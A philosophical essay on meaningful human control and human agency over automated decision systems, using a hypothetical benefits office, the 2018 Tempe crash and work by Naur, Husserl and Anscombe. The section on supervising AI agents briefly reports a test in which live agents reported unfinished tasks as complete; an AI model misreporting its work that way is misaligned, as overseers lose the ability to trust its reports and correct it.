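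*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* offers a different reply, based on roles. Even if everybody has some reason to care about a student's progress, her supervisor has a particular duty to make time for her because of his role. A system that tracks the duties of that role therefore tracks his own reasons. This works well for an office, where duties to claimants come with the post. But the post gives Carla the same duties as Ben without giving her his knowledge.

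### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes four properties that a system should have, and illustrates them with automated cars and software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

The designers should define the situations in which people may use the system, on moral as well as technical grounds, and keep its use within them. People and software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. These are incompatible if, for example, an employer takes "creativity" to mean one thing and the software measures another. The people involved should have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. What the system does should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who are aware of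 their moral responsibility, so that an investigator can trace a bad outcome to the choices behind it.

The requirement about ability and authority can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager with the final say over hiring violates the second requirement if he merely signs off the software's recommendations. Carla violates it too, and the office violates the first if it holds her responsible for the address rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to software engineering. It warns that an organisation preserves a responsibility gap "by design" if it calls someone responsible while control lies elsewhere, though it acknowledges that no strong evidence yet supports the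 practice it recommends.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Their treatment of ability brings the reasons view close to the strongest version of the authority view. The two views still differ on what a usable power to decide achieves, as a fatal crash shows.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated system made a mistake.

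In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its developers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent false alarms from triggering emergency manoeuvres. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. The investigators concluded that Vasquez's phone had distracted her.

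The car plainly failed at world-tracking, because it detected an object in time but did not respond to the fact that the object was a person crossing the road. It did track a human reason, though, since the one-second delay responded to the developers' wish to avoid false alarms. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, the software gave a fairly near engineering reason priority over a distant and much weightier one.

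The system failed the tracking condition even with Vasquez included, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators as part of the system. Even if her task was to supply the response that the software lacked, a system that depends on one person's attention responds to pedestrians only as reliably as that person does, and Uber had made her attention less reliable. Some months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The investigators also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages.

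Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez presumably knew that others would hold her to account, but it is much less clear whether she understood what the software would do when somebody crossed in the wrong place. The developers knew about the delay and relied on the driver to deal with emergencies. If no one both understood the software's limits and recognised that they would answer for them, the tracing condition was not met, as in the case of the programmers and commanders. But a manager at Uber may have done both, in which case the death traces to him. The investigators wrote mainly about the company's safety culture, so their findings do not establish what any one manager understood.

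In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 Vasquez, who was in the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. On the authority view, she had control and failed to use it, since the wheel and brake both worked. On the reasons view, she can be at fault for not watching the road even though the car was never under meaningful human control.

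Researchers have since begun to study the tracking and tracing conditions among drivers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study that applied them in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of how people drive, and compares different ways of sharing control with the automation. Combining the two methods is sensible because a driver can feel in control of a car that would not respond to a pedestrian.

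### Supervising AI agents in advance

Software agents that carry out many small actions on their own make an operator's position even harder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a researcher whose AI secretary answers messages and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she had to approve each action, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would find problems after they had done harm.

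Under the proposal, she exercises most of her control beforehand by writing a "normative agenda", which sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose the secretary declines several meetings, each for a good local reason, and at the end of the week she notices that most were with students. She had never written down that students come first, because she had never needed to. The agenda is thus a way to make software track distant reasons, including some that its author discovers only when the agent neglects them.

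She also remains answerable for harm within the scope of her role, even if she took every reasonable precaution. She owes the people affected an explanation, though they may have no grounds to blame her.

Agendas and inspection logs could create an illusion of control if people fill them in just to satisfy a regulator. The paper's requirements, such as that a person can check the agent's record against the agenda, make a sham easier to detect but cannot prevent one. Evidence also suggests that current agents would be hard to supervise this way. The paper cites a test of live agents that found 11 kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. The paper concludes that people should postpone high-risk uses until the technology can support proper inspection, which seems right if the supervisor sees little beyond the agent's own report.

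The reasons view comes closest here to requiring people to keep their understanding up to date, because the researcher learns from every round of inspection. But the account covers only one person supervising her own agents. It leaves out institutional and shared control, so it doesn't address what should happen when she leaves and someone else inherits the agenda.

### Control over machine learning in science

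*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) applies the two conditions to research. Here a method must respond to the standards of a scientific community, and at least one scientist must be able to explain, by those standards, how it produced its result. Biologists can do this for the polymerase chain reaction, a routine technique for copying DNA, because they can check and explain each step. Scientists often cannot do this for a large neural network, which may classify scans as cancerous because of non-medical information accidentally left in the images, much as the other classifier relied on snow.

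The philosopher Paul Humphreys feared that such opacity would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks this fear is overstated, because control comes in degrees and depends on the goal. In cancer genomics, biologists who want to explain the disease have little control, because the models are too large to translate into an account of which parts of a cell do what. Opacity matters much less when they want to sort tumours into types, because they can check the model's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and decide, for instance, whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

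The claims office has both kinds of goal. Auditors could compare Ana's scores with the results of full investigations, and might find that the scores sort claims well. The office would then have some control over the sorting, but a claimant who asks why she was refused needs an explanation. Ratti warns that scientists who adopt a tool tend to adopt the goals it serves well, so biologists who set out to explain cancer may end up predicting it. An office with an accurate score that nobody can explain may likewise stop treating explanation as part of its job.

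### How much understanding tracing requires

So the reasons view already requires understanding, and its dispute with the continuity view is about how much is needed and for how long. The tracing condition requires little on either point. It needs only one person, at any stage from the first design to the present use, to be "in the position to understand". On the technical side, she only has to understand what the system can do and what may result. She does not have to know why each rule exists.

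Tracking depends on people more than this suggests. Imagine that the city bans short lets and the fraud that worried Ana dies out. Her address rule would still lower scores, but the reason for it would be gone, so the unchanged software would no longer track the reasons that matter. Ben would probably notice, because he knows what the rule was for. Someone who knew only what the rule does might run it for another ten years. So an office that wants its system to stay under control in practice needs somebody who understands the reasons now, although neither condition states this.

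Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to requiring unbroken understanding in one passage. They write that tracing is more than a way to find someone to blame, and that it requires that "there always are individual humans along the chain" who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with their formal definition, which a person in the "design history" can satisfy. If we give priority to "always", somebody capable must be available for as long as the system runs, but that person would not need to have learned from a predecessor.

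### Objections and replies

Many people who want to apply the theory find it too vague. Calvert collects several such complaints. One comes from Merel Ekelhof, who has studied military targeting and argues that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which people must apply them. Calvert responds by making the theory more specific. He and his colleagues have developed a score for tracing in automated driving, based on how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The score could help an engineer compare two designs, but it will be no better than the judgments about people that go into it.

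Greater precision does not help when the reasons conflict. An employer may want software that handles more applicants, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would involve both groups in setting the system's moral limits, and expect those limits to stay blurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because their values differ. The theory therefore requires an office to decide which reasons its system should serve, but does not specify which ones.

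Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say that they cannot specify how much of each property is enough, and that the answer depends on the context. They still hold that a system which entirely lacks one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, and that improving any of them gives people more control. This is more useful to a designer choosing between two screens for Carla than to a court deciding whether her involvement was meaningful, or to a claimant whose office has declared a low level sufficient.

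The most important objection for continuity concerns a designer who has left. Suppose Ana, the only person who met the tracing condition, has retired. She is still part of the design history, so the system might remain under meaningful human control by the formal definition even though nobody in the office understands it. A defender can appeal to the passage containing "always", and I think that is the better reading, since a retired designer cannot prevent anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer another remedy. They call for links between decisions and outcomes, which would require the office to log who decided what, and they acknowledge that this is stricter than the original form of tracing. An investigator could use the log to find Ana, and it might mention the fraud in the short-let flats. But it would not include the exception for refuges, because she never wrote it down.

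### The verdict on the claims office

Ben's files meet both conditions. Ben is part of the system, and he notices what the score leaves out about the woman from the refuge, so the decision responds to the right reason. He also knows how the score can be wrong and that he will have to answer for the result.

Carla's files fail the tracking condition, because neither she nor the software would respond differently to the woman from the refuge. Carla knows that people will hold her to account, which is half of what tracing requires, but she does not understand the score. Ana or Ben, who work elsewhere in the office, could supply the missing understanding, and the system would then meet the tracing condition. This would not help the woman unless one of them saw her file or changed the rule.

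Ana fares better on this view than on the authority view. While she works at the office, the refusals can be traced to her, even if she never opens a file. After she retires, she counts only under the formal definition, and the office needs someone else.

Dov could be that person. He meets the tracing condition as fully as Ben does if he has worked out the criteria well enough to see that the address rule should not apply to someone leaving a refuge, and if he accepts that he must answer for the decisions. On the reasons view, it does not matter that Ben learned the rule from Ana and Dov learned it from papers in a filing cabinet.

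## The view that agency requires understanding passed on without a break

A system that makes decisions about people may run for decades, and those who chose its criteria will eventually leave. On the continuity view, their successors have agency over the system only if they learned what the criteria are for from someone who already knew, rather than from files. An office that loses the last person with this understanding no longer really decides its cases, even if it has filled every post and answers every claim on time.

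### A view assembled from several authors

No author seems to have stated this view in full. The argument below is reconstructed from the work of two philosophers, a computer scientist and the founder of an AI company, none of whom draws its conclusion.

1. To exercise agency over a decision is to settle it for reasons that one can grasp, apply to new cases and revise.
2. In a lasting system, earlier people set those reasons, and a later person can grasp them only by receiving them from people who held them.
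3. Where nobody passes the reasons on, the later person can approve or halt the system's decisions but cannot settle or revise them.
4. So presence and authority without inherited understanding do not amount to agency.

Without the word "only" in the second premise, the argument would still show that Carla needs to understand the criteria, but Dov could qualify as easily as Ben could.

The reconstruction also supplies the links between the premises. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, the main source for the first premise, wrote about individual actions, not systems that outlast their makers. Edmund Husserl and Peter Naur, who support the second, wrote about how people keep geometry and computer programs alive. KunYuan, who supports the third, worries that AI will make people's judgments for them, but does not require anyone to have had a teacher.

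### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for the person's reason for acting, applies to it. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate this with a man moving a pencil across a page. He is moving it to draw a robot, and he is drawing the robot to express his enthusiasm for people working with AI. He knows all of this without having to watch his hand.

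Anscombe called a person's knowledge of what he is doing on purpose "practical knowledge". Schwenkler (2011) explains in *Perception and Practical Knowledge* that it differs both from the person's knowledge of what he does unintentionally and from other people's knowledge of what he does on purpose. A man who taps his foot without meaning to may have to notice the tapping to know about it, as anyone else in the room would.

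Her best-known illustration is a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects what is in the basket. Ben resembles the shopper because he changes the result to fit the purpose when the score would refuse somebody the benefit is meant for.

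Carla has some practical knowledge, because she knows that she is clearing files to meet her quota. If someone asks why the woman from the refuge is getting no money, Carla can reply that the score was low, but she can't explain why it was low. Zhang and Varshney describe a similar failure when the man lets an AI tool draw the robot's arm. If asked why he shaded it that way, he can only say that the AI did it. Watercolour also has effects that a painter has not planned, but he could explain those through his technique. Zhang and Varshney conclude that the AI tool reduces the man's practical knowledge. This cautious claim seems right, since he still knows that he is making a picture of a robot.

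Even this much knowledge may not be necessary. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and does not know whether he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he made them intentionally. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's book, likewise concludes that knowing one's act is not a strict requirement. Philosophers also dispute whether practical knowledge can do without observation, since it concerns events in the world. *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* (Li 2026) discusses Adrian Haddock's recent proposal that it needs both an observational and a non-observational part.

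The continuity view does not need to settle either dispute. The man with the carbon paper at least knows what he is trying to do and why, while Carla knows less than that about the address rule. And nobody expects Ben to decide a claim without looking at the file.

The part of the first premise that requires people to be able to apply their reasons to new cases and revise them comes from another British philosopher, Gilbert Ryle, whose account of having a theory Naur adopted. Anscombe requires neither ability. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, answer questions about them and argue about them. In Naur's example, a student who can state that force equals mass times acceleration does not have the theory of Newtonian mechanics until she sees how it applies to pendulums and planets and can recognise similar cases. Naur thinks that no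 set of rules could capture these similarities, any more than rules could capture the likeness between two faces.

People also act intentionally on plans they only partly grasp. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can explain what he is doing as part of what the crew is doing, and the captain can explain the rest. Zhang and Varshney call this "epistemic deferment", a term they take from the philosopher Ben Laurence. If it is enough for somebody else in the organisation to understand, Carla could defer to Ana in the same way. But deferment has to end with a person who knows, and once Ana and Ben have gone, Carla has nobody to defer to.

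### Geometry without its beginnings

Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology, asked how a science can survive for centuries without losing its meaning. His 1936 essay on the question appears with a much longer introduction by Derrida in *Husserl's Origin of Geometry*. Geometry began when somebody first got from the rough shapes of things to exact ones, such as from roundness to the circle. Writing let this insight outlast the people who had it, but it also let readers accept the results without having the insight. Husserl compares this to skimming a newspaper, when what we read simply becomes our opinion. To recover the insight, a reader has to "reactivate" it by going through the thinking that first made it evident.

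No geometer could do this for the whole science every time he worked, because he would never get to anything new. Husserl accepted that people must build on results they have not retraced. But he thought they must have inherited the ability to retrace them, or geometry would be "a tradition empty of meaning". He believed this had happened. Schools taught pupils to handle ready-made concepts by strict methods, with drawn figures in place of the original insight, and applied geometry was so useful that people hardly felt the loss.

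Husserl's account shows that a method can pass unbroken from one generation to the next even when the understanding behind it is lost. Suppose Carla trains her successor, who trains another, and each learns only which button to press and when to ask a manager for help. The office would then have an unbroken line of trained officials, none of whom knows what the address rule is for. The continuity view requires that they pass on this understanding too. Husserl's account also suggests why managers might not notice the problem, since they have little reason to ask what a system means while it still produces results.

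Husserl only partly supports the second premise, however. He complains that people have lost the ability to return to the sources of their methods, but he also says that a reader can make a written meaning evident again, and this seems to apply to Dov.

### Programs that outlive their programmers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur is much less hopeful about written records. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programmers mainly produce a theory, in Ryle's sense, of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why the part is as it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

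One of his two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group of programmers had written it for one language, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code, extensive written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original group. It sent the original programmers its proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities described at length in the documentation and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design.

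Other programmers later took over the new compiler without help from the original group. After about ten years, one of the original programmers learned that the old structure was still visible, but that many additions of different kinds had made it ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since its design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites using the system received documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the installers cleared up easily.

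Naur describes a program's history in terms of life, death and revival. A program lives as long as a team that has its theory remains in charge of it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. People discover that it is dead when they need to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students play under a teacher's guidance. Naur concludes that reviving a program's theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

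The claims office could die in this sense without anyone noticing. Carla's office would look as healthy as Ben's until something, such as a ban on short lets, forced somebody to revise the address rule.

Naur offers the best support for the second premise, but it is limited. He reports two cases, from his own experience or from people directly involved, and does not compare them with teams that managed well from documents. He also qualifies the claim about revival, saying that in practice a new team will nearly always know something of the old theory, and that an attempted revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original.

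He advises a team that inherits a dead program to throw it away and solve the problem afresh. By this advice, Dov, at the claims office, should stop guessing at Ana's reasons and write his own criteria. He would then be an author, as Ana was, and an author does not need inherited understanding. So even if the argument succeeds, an office needs an unbroken line of understanding only if it wants to keep using the system it inherited.

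Electronic Book Review's *Automation and Loss of Knowledge* (2023), which draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, makes a philosophical version of Naur's point. People can store information on a shelf or a disk, but it becomes knowledge only when somebody understands it. The essay imagines a forgotten book that reveals our future with AI. Its owner has not read it, so it is useless to him. He then reads it without understanding it, memorises it, and recites passages in debates until he applies one nonsensically and embarrasses himself. Finally he studies the book until he sees how its contents connect with each other and with the rest of what he knows. Dov's critics would place Dov at the recitation stage. But the book's owner reaches the last stage without help from anyone who had understood the book before him.

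### Signing without judging

KunYuan builds AI systems and founded TRANTOR LABS, a small AI research company in Singapore. KunYuan's 2026 essay distinguishing formal from substantive participation appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. It is a position piece, written in Chinese and translated with substantial help from AI. Its cases are imagined, so it is useful for the distinction it draws, not as evidence.

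Formal participation means holding a visible position and carrying out procedural steps such as signing and approving. To participate substantively, people must understand the process, form a judgment, take responsibility and have real influence on the institution's direction. In KunYuan's example, a judge receives a draft opinion from an AI system that has matched precedents and ranked statutes, then revises the wording and issues it. The record shows a human judge and would be the same if she had worked through the case herself, but she may never learn which precedents the system left out.

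The essay's main argument is that making a final decision differs in kind from judging. Someone making a final decision chooses among options already ranked, on evidence already sorted, while judging also requires defining the problem, sifting conflicting evidence, constructing reasons and bearing the consequences of being wrong. Carla makes final decisions in this sense, but she cannot judge a case by the purpose of the address rule, let alone revise it.

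Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience must be redefined as the sustained capacity for people to remain active authors of meaning, judgment and responsibility* similarly describes officials who handle exceptions instead of routinely making decisions, often with no real influence over how the system works or how their employer measures success. Many never chose this arrangement but must accept it to keep their jobs.

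The distinction is too sharp in one respect. People have long relied on clerks, advisers and textbooks to sort evidence, and a minister who chooses among three options in a briefing can still exercise judgment. She might ask why there is no fourth option, or notice that one of the three would be unpopular in the north. KunYuan acknowledges that a vigilant manager could set an AI briefing aside and return to the raw data, but thinks that most will not, because they have little incentive to. If so, the third premise depends partly on how people behave, and needs evidence on whether officials who lack understanding fail to affect outcomes.

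KunYuan is most relevant to continuity where it discusses students. A person who could once do mental arithmetic knows she has lost the skill and can practise it again, but a student who has always let AI define the question and select the evidence may never have learned to do either, and would find it hard to notice the gap. If such students went on to run the claims office, they could not teach these skills to their successors.

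### How strong a claim to make

The strongest form of the continuity view, that a person has no agency without inherited understanding, is hard to believe. A cook who finds a dead stranger's recipe and halves the sugar because his guests dislike sweet food has made a decision about the cake, even though nobody taught him why the recipe called for so much. This version would also need an exception for authors like Ana, who inherited nothing.

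A more plausible version concerns collective agency over consequential decisions. An individual may get by with a recipe, but a public that cannot say what its benefit rules are for is not really governing its benefits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines effective human agency in a way that suits this version. It is people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. The paper represents it as a number that varies over time:

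H_agency(t) ∈ [0, 1]

A value of 0 means no meaningful agency, and 1 means strong and effective human influence. The value could fall even if nobody's formal powers changed. For example, many individually reasonable decisions might gradually weaken the institutions through which people raise objections and revise objectives. If people also permanently lost any realistic way to restore those institutions, they would no longer have effective influence.

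This describes a larger version of Carla's office well. But the paper leaves open how influence is spread among people, so a high value might mean that a handful of experts understood everything. It also does not claim that understanding must pass from person to person. The most serious case it describes is a permanent loss, and a break that someone like Dov could repair would not be permanent.

Susienka gives a reason to limit the claim to consequential decisions. She argues that judges, doctors and citizens who hand high-stakes decisions to AI risk degrading human dignity, even if the system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. People in these roles owe it to those affected to bear the moral weight of the decision themselves. Nobody seems to owe this to a person whose spam filter misplaces an email. Her argument supports having humans make high-stakes decisions, but it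 does not show that they must have learned how from a predecessor, since a doctor could bear the moral weight of a decision she had learned to make from books.

The weakest version treats continuity as the best practical safeguard. It accepts that Dov may well have agency, but holds that an office takes an unnecessary risk if it counts on finding somebody like him. The main alternative is to keep better records. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on decision-making in companies, recommends storing experts' reasoning in knowledge graphs, networks of linked facts that software can reason from and people can consult. This is meant to limit "uninvention", the loss of know-how as experts retire and firms automate more of their work.

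Naur would expect the graph to preserve the reasons Ana could state, but not her ability to recognise which new cases resemble old ones. The paper reserves abstract goals and some new situations for people, because machines cannot access the reasoning those require. A record is also likely to help least in these situations. An office could test this by giving the same unusual files to Ben and to a newcomer with a good graph. The two stronger versions cannot be tested this way, because the newcomer would lack the right history however well he did.

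### Medicines, engines and taxis

Ordinary examples seem to count against the first premise. A man with an infected tooth can decide to take an antibiotic without knowing how it kills bacteria. Most drivers decide where to go without being able to explain how their engines work. People would have very little agency if they had it only over what they understood.

Tools are often useful because their users do not have to understand or direct them in detail. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that AI lets people set a goal and some constraints and leave the means to the system. A driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action, and it must sometimes avoid an accident before it could consult anyone. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) similarly advises that giving an AI system high-level goals will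 often work better than micromanaging it.

A defender of the continuity view can reply that agency requires understanding purposes and criteria, not mechanism. The passenger knows where she wants to go and will notice if the taxi takes her somewhere else. The man with the toothache knows what the antibiotic is for and that he should go back to the dentist if the pain gets worse. Carla does not know what the address rule is for, so she cannot tell when it has gone wrong. KunYuan responds similarly to the comparison with calculators and navigation systems, arguing that people who use a calculator already know what they want to calculate and why, whereas an AI system can define the problem before they have thought about it.

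This reply makes it reasonable to apply the first premise to modern AI. In a personal blog post, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Pettersen (2026) accepts that such systems may have too many parameters for anyone to follow. He thinks they can still be intelligible in practice if people can find out what a system is designed to optimise, what assumptions are built into it, which groups appear in its data and what information is unavailable to it.

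Selbst and Barocas, whom Zhang and Varshney cite, distinguish inscrutable systems, which are too complex for people to comprehend, from nonintuitive ones, whose workings are visible but do not match any reason that people find meaningful. Ana's rules are not inscrutable, but Carla would find them nonintuitive even if her screen listed them. According to the reply, she lacks agency because she does not see the reasons for the rules.

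### What the reply concedes

The reply is a good one, but anyone who holds the continuity view and accepts it can no longer object to AI systems just for being opaque. The office could replace Ana's rules with a neural network that nobody understands and keep its agency, as long as people passed on what the network was for and how to judge its results.

The reply also weakens the support from Naur. The new group mainly lacked the original programmers' grasp of how the compiler's parts fitted together, which is knowledge of mechanism. Naur does say that a programmer's theory connects the program with the world, which is closer to knowing what a rule is for. But his most striking evidence for learning in person concerns knowledge of mechanism, which the reply no longer requires.

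Purposes are also easier to write down than skills. "Added after a fraud in short-let flats; ignore for people leaving refuges" would have fitted on an index card, and it would have helped the woman whom the office refused after Ana retired. A defender of the view can say that Ana could have listed only the exceptions she had thought of, and that she might have recognised others on sight, such as a family that had moved twice because of a flood. This is plausible, but the argument then depends on how often unforeseen exceptions occur.

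The hardest problem is where to draw the line between purposes and mechanism. A passenger can see whether she has arrived, but an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, because the claimant may go away. The harder it is to tell from the result whether the purpose has been met, the more of the criteria somebody has to understand. This is easy enough with Ana's written rules, since each criterion is there to read. A neural network trained on past files may contain no address rule that anybody could look up, so somebody would have to test it or study how it works to find out whether it treats a move to a refuge as a sign of fraud. The distinction that rescues the first premise is therefore clearer for antibiotics than for many of the systems that worry people.

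The speaker at Oxford sees a similar difficulty. He says that at some point a person's apparent judgment is no longer hers, and she has merely turned on a kind of "autocomplete for life", and he asks where that point lies. For decisions like those of the claims office, a reasonable answer is that she passes it when she can no longer tell whether the system is serving the purpose she gave it. The first premise holds if it requires only that she be able to tell this.

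### Who qualifies in the claims office

Ana has agency over the system while she works there. She chose the criteria for her own reasons and can change them when those reasons no longer apply, so she does not need a teacher. Her agency ends when she retires, but the office keeps its agency because she taught Ben.

Ben is the clearest case because he understands the criteria and learned them from Ana. He also needs the authority to act on what he knows, since the continuity view requires authority as well as unbroken understanding.

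Carla has no agency over the decisions. More time and more information on her screen would satisfy the strongest version of the authority view, but they would help her only if she also learned from them what the rules were for. She would probably learn that by working at the desk next to Ben's for six months.

Whether Dov has agency depends on how strong the claim is. On the strongest version he has none, however well he explains the criteria. On the collective version, the office lost its agency over the system when Ana and Ben left, and Dov's work in the archive does not restore it, though he could start again with criteria of his own. If continuity is only the best safeguard, he may have agency, in which case the office was lucky to have it without that safeguard.

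While Dov is working out Ana's reasons, he is like the detective, who corrects his list to match the basket. If he then sees that women who have left refuges are being refused because of the address rule, and changes the rule, he is correcting the basket, as the shopper does. A defender of the two stronger versions has to explain why that is still not enough for agency.

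## The view that agency belongs to whoever frames the choice or can stop it

Suppose the claims office hires Dov only as its archivist, and he works out exactly why the address rule harms women leaving refuges. The office keeps the rule anyway. He understands the decision better than anyone else there but has no say in it. This is a reason to think agency depends on power instead of understanding, though it has to be more power than Carla has when she approves a score. On the authorship view, agency belongs to whoever can set the terms of a decision, and on a related view it belongs to whoever can stop one before it takes effect.

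### A recruiter with somebody else's idea of merit

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) gives the fullest argument for authorship. It is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. Its main example is a firm that trains a hiring system on its past records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". A recruiter reads the ranked shortlist and decides whom to advance. She can override the ranking at any point, and the firm can say afterwards who signed off on each decision.

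Walton thinks nobody exercised judgment on the most important question, what makes someone a good hire. The recruiter took her definition of merit from data she had never examined, and the firm got it with the software. The vendor may have thought hard about "high performer" as a general target for its product, but it never asked whether this was the right standard for this firm and this job.

Walton separates two problems that people conflate as "the responsibility gap". In the one Matthias described, nobody is connected closely enough to the outcome to be responsible for it. In the other, which Walton calls an "answerability gap", the firm, the vendor and the recruiter are all connected to the outcome, but none of them made the judgment they would have to answer for. The recruiter then becomes a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame, partly because the firm can easily dismiss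 her and give the same ranking to her successor.

Carla's office does not quite have an answerability gap, because Ana chose the criteria for her own reasons. In Walton's terms, blaming Carla instead of Ana puts responsibility on the wrong person. The office would have a gap if it had bought the score from a supplier and nobody had ever asked whether a change of address should count.

### Why authorship comes before control

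Walton accepts that the recruiter's firm may meet both conditions of the reasons view, tracking and tracing. The system responds to the firm's stated reasons, and its behaviour traces back to people who understand it. But both conditions take the criteria as given and concern whether people control the system by them. Walton places authorship before control because somebody has to decide what merit is before anyone can check whether the software responds to it.

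A defender of the reasons view can object that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, not to whatever reasons the firm happens to have. If the old records reflect prejudice, the system already fails that test. Walton replies that anyone who calls the firm's idea of merit defective is relying on a better idea, which somebody must also answer for. This reply works well against a theory that leaves open which reasons a system should serve, but less well against Veluwenkamp, who thinks that systems should respond to normative reasons, which are facts. If there are facts about whom the firm ought to hire, people have to discover them, and nobody has to decide what they are.

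Walton also argues that authoring a decision is different from getting the criteria right. He imagines a support desk where software sorts requests by how likely they are to escalate. Everybody agrees on what escalation means, and the operator understands the software, but she works down the list without deciding how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. She has therefore authored nothing, even though the criteria are fine. The commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is the opposite case, because he is the author of a wrong decision. His example is more convincing, since it is hard to see what anybody has lost if support requests arrive in an order that everyone endorses.

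### Where judgment is needed

Walton holds that a decision has an author only if someone exercises judgment at five points: deciding what the system is for, what counts as a good output, and what to check the output against, then accepting the particular output and standing behind the result. People can settle the purpose and the standards once, away from the daily work, but they have to check, accept and stand behind the output in every case. A serious failure at any point can spoil the whole, so careful checking cannot rescue a decision made for a purpose that nobody examined. Some coding tools have a setting, which developers call "YOLO mode", that removes the acceptance step by letting the software run commands and change files without approval.

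A doctor who uses AI to draft her notes can meet all five requirements. She wants an accurate record, and her profession has set the standards for it. She compares the draft with what happened during the visit, nothing enters the record until she signs it, and she is responsible for its contents. She did not invent the standards, but Walton says she adopted them when she entered a profession that holds her to them. The recruiter's firm, by contrast, merely procured a definition of merit.

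This distinction would be hard to apply from outside. If the head of Carla's office had bought the scoring system and signed a memo endorsing its criteria, the memo would read the same whether he had argued about the address rule for a week or signed after ten minutes. Walton requires that somebody actually made the judgment, so being ready to defend the criteria if asked is not enough. He concedes that good design cannot supply that judgment, since a recruiter can click past a warning however bright it is. He advises keeping the step of producing an output separate from the step of accepting it, holding the standards outside the model, and recording who made each choice.

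Several people can share authorship, as the makers of a film do. The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward similarly splits agency into deciding what to do and carrying it out, and thinks that different people can do each. *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* (2024) explains this view but objects to its natural reading, on which the person who carries out a decision literally acts on the decider's reasons. Carla, for example, carries out Ana's policy but can't act on a reason about short-let flats that she has never heard.

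Walton allows that a sufficiently capable future system might be the author of a decision. The answerability gap would then close without any person having decided anything. Authorship is therefore a test of human agency only if we also require the author to be a person or a group of people.

### The power to interrupt

*Delegation Is Not Distribution* (hn.cbp, 2026) proposes a different test. It argues that agency requires "custody", the ability to interrupt, veto or reclaim a decision before it becomes final. The pseudonymous essay, posted on the research repository Zenodo, has not been peer reviewed and offers no cases or data, so its value lies in the distinction it draws.

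People keep control of a decision when they distribute it, but not when they delegate it. A committee that argues about a loan until it agrees has distributed the decision, because each member can still change the outcome. If the members instead feed information into a system that none of them can fully interrupt, they have delegated the decision, even though each still has a task. On this account, a group can be responsible only if it can decide otherwise as a group.

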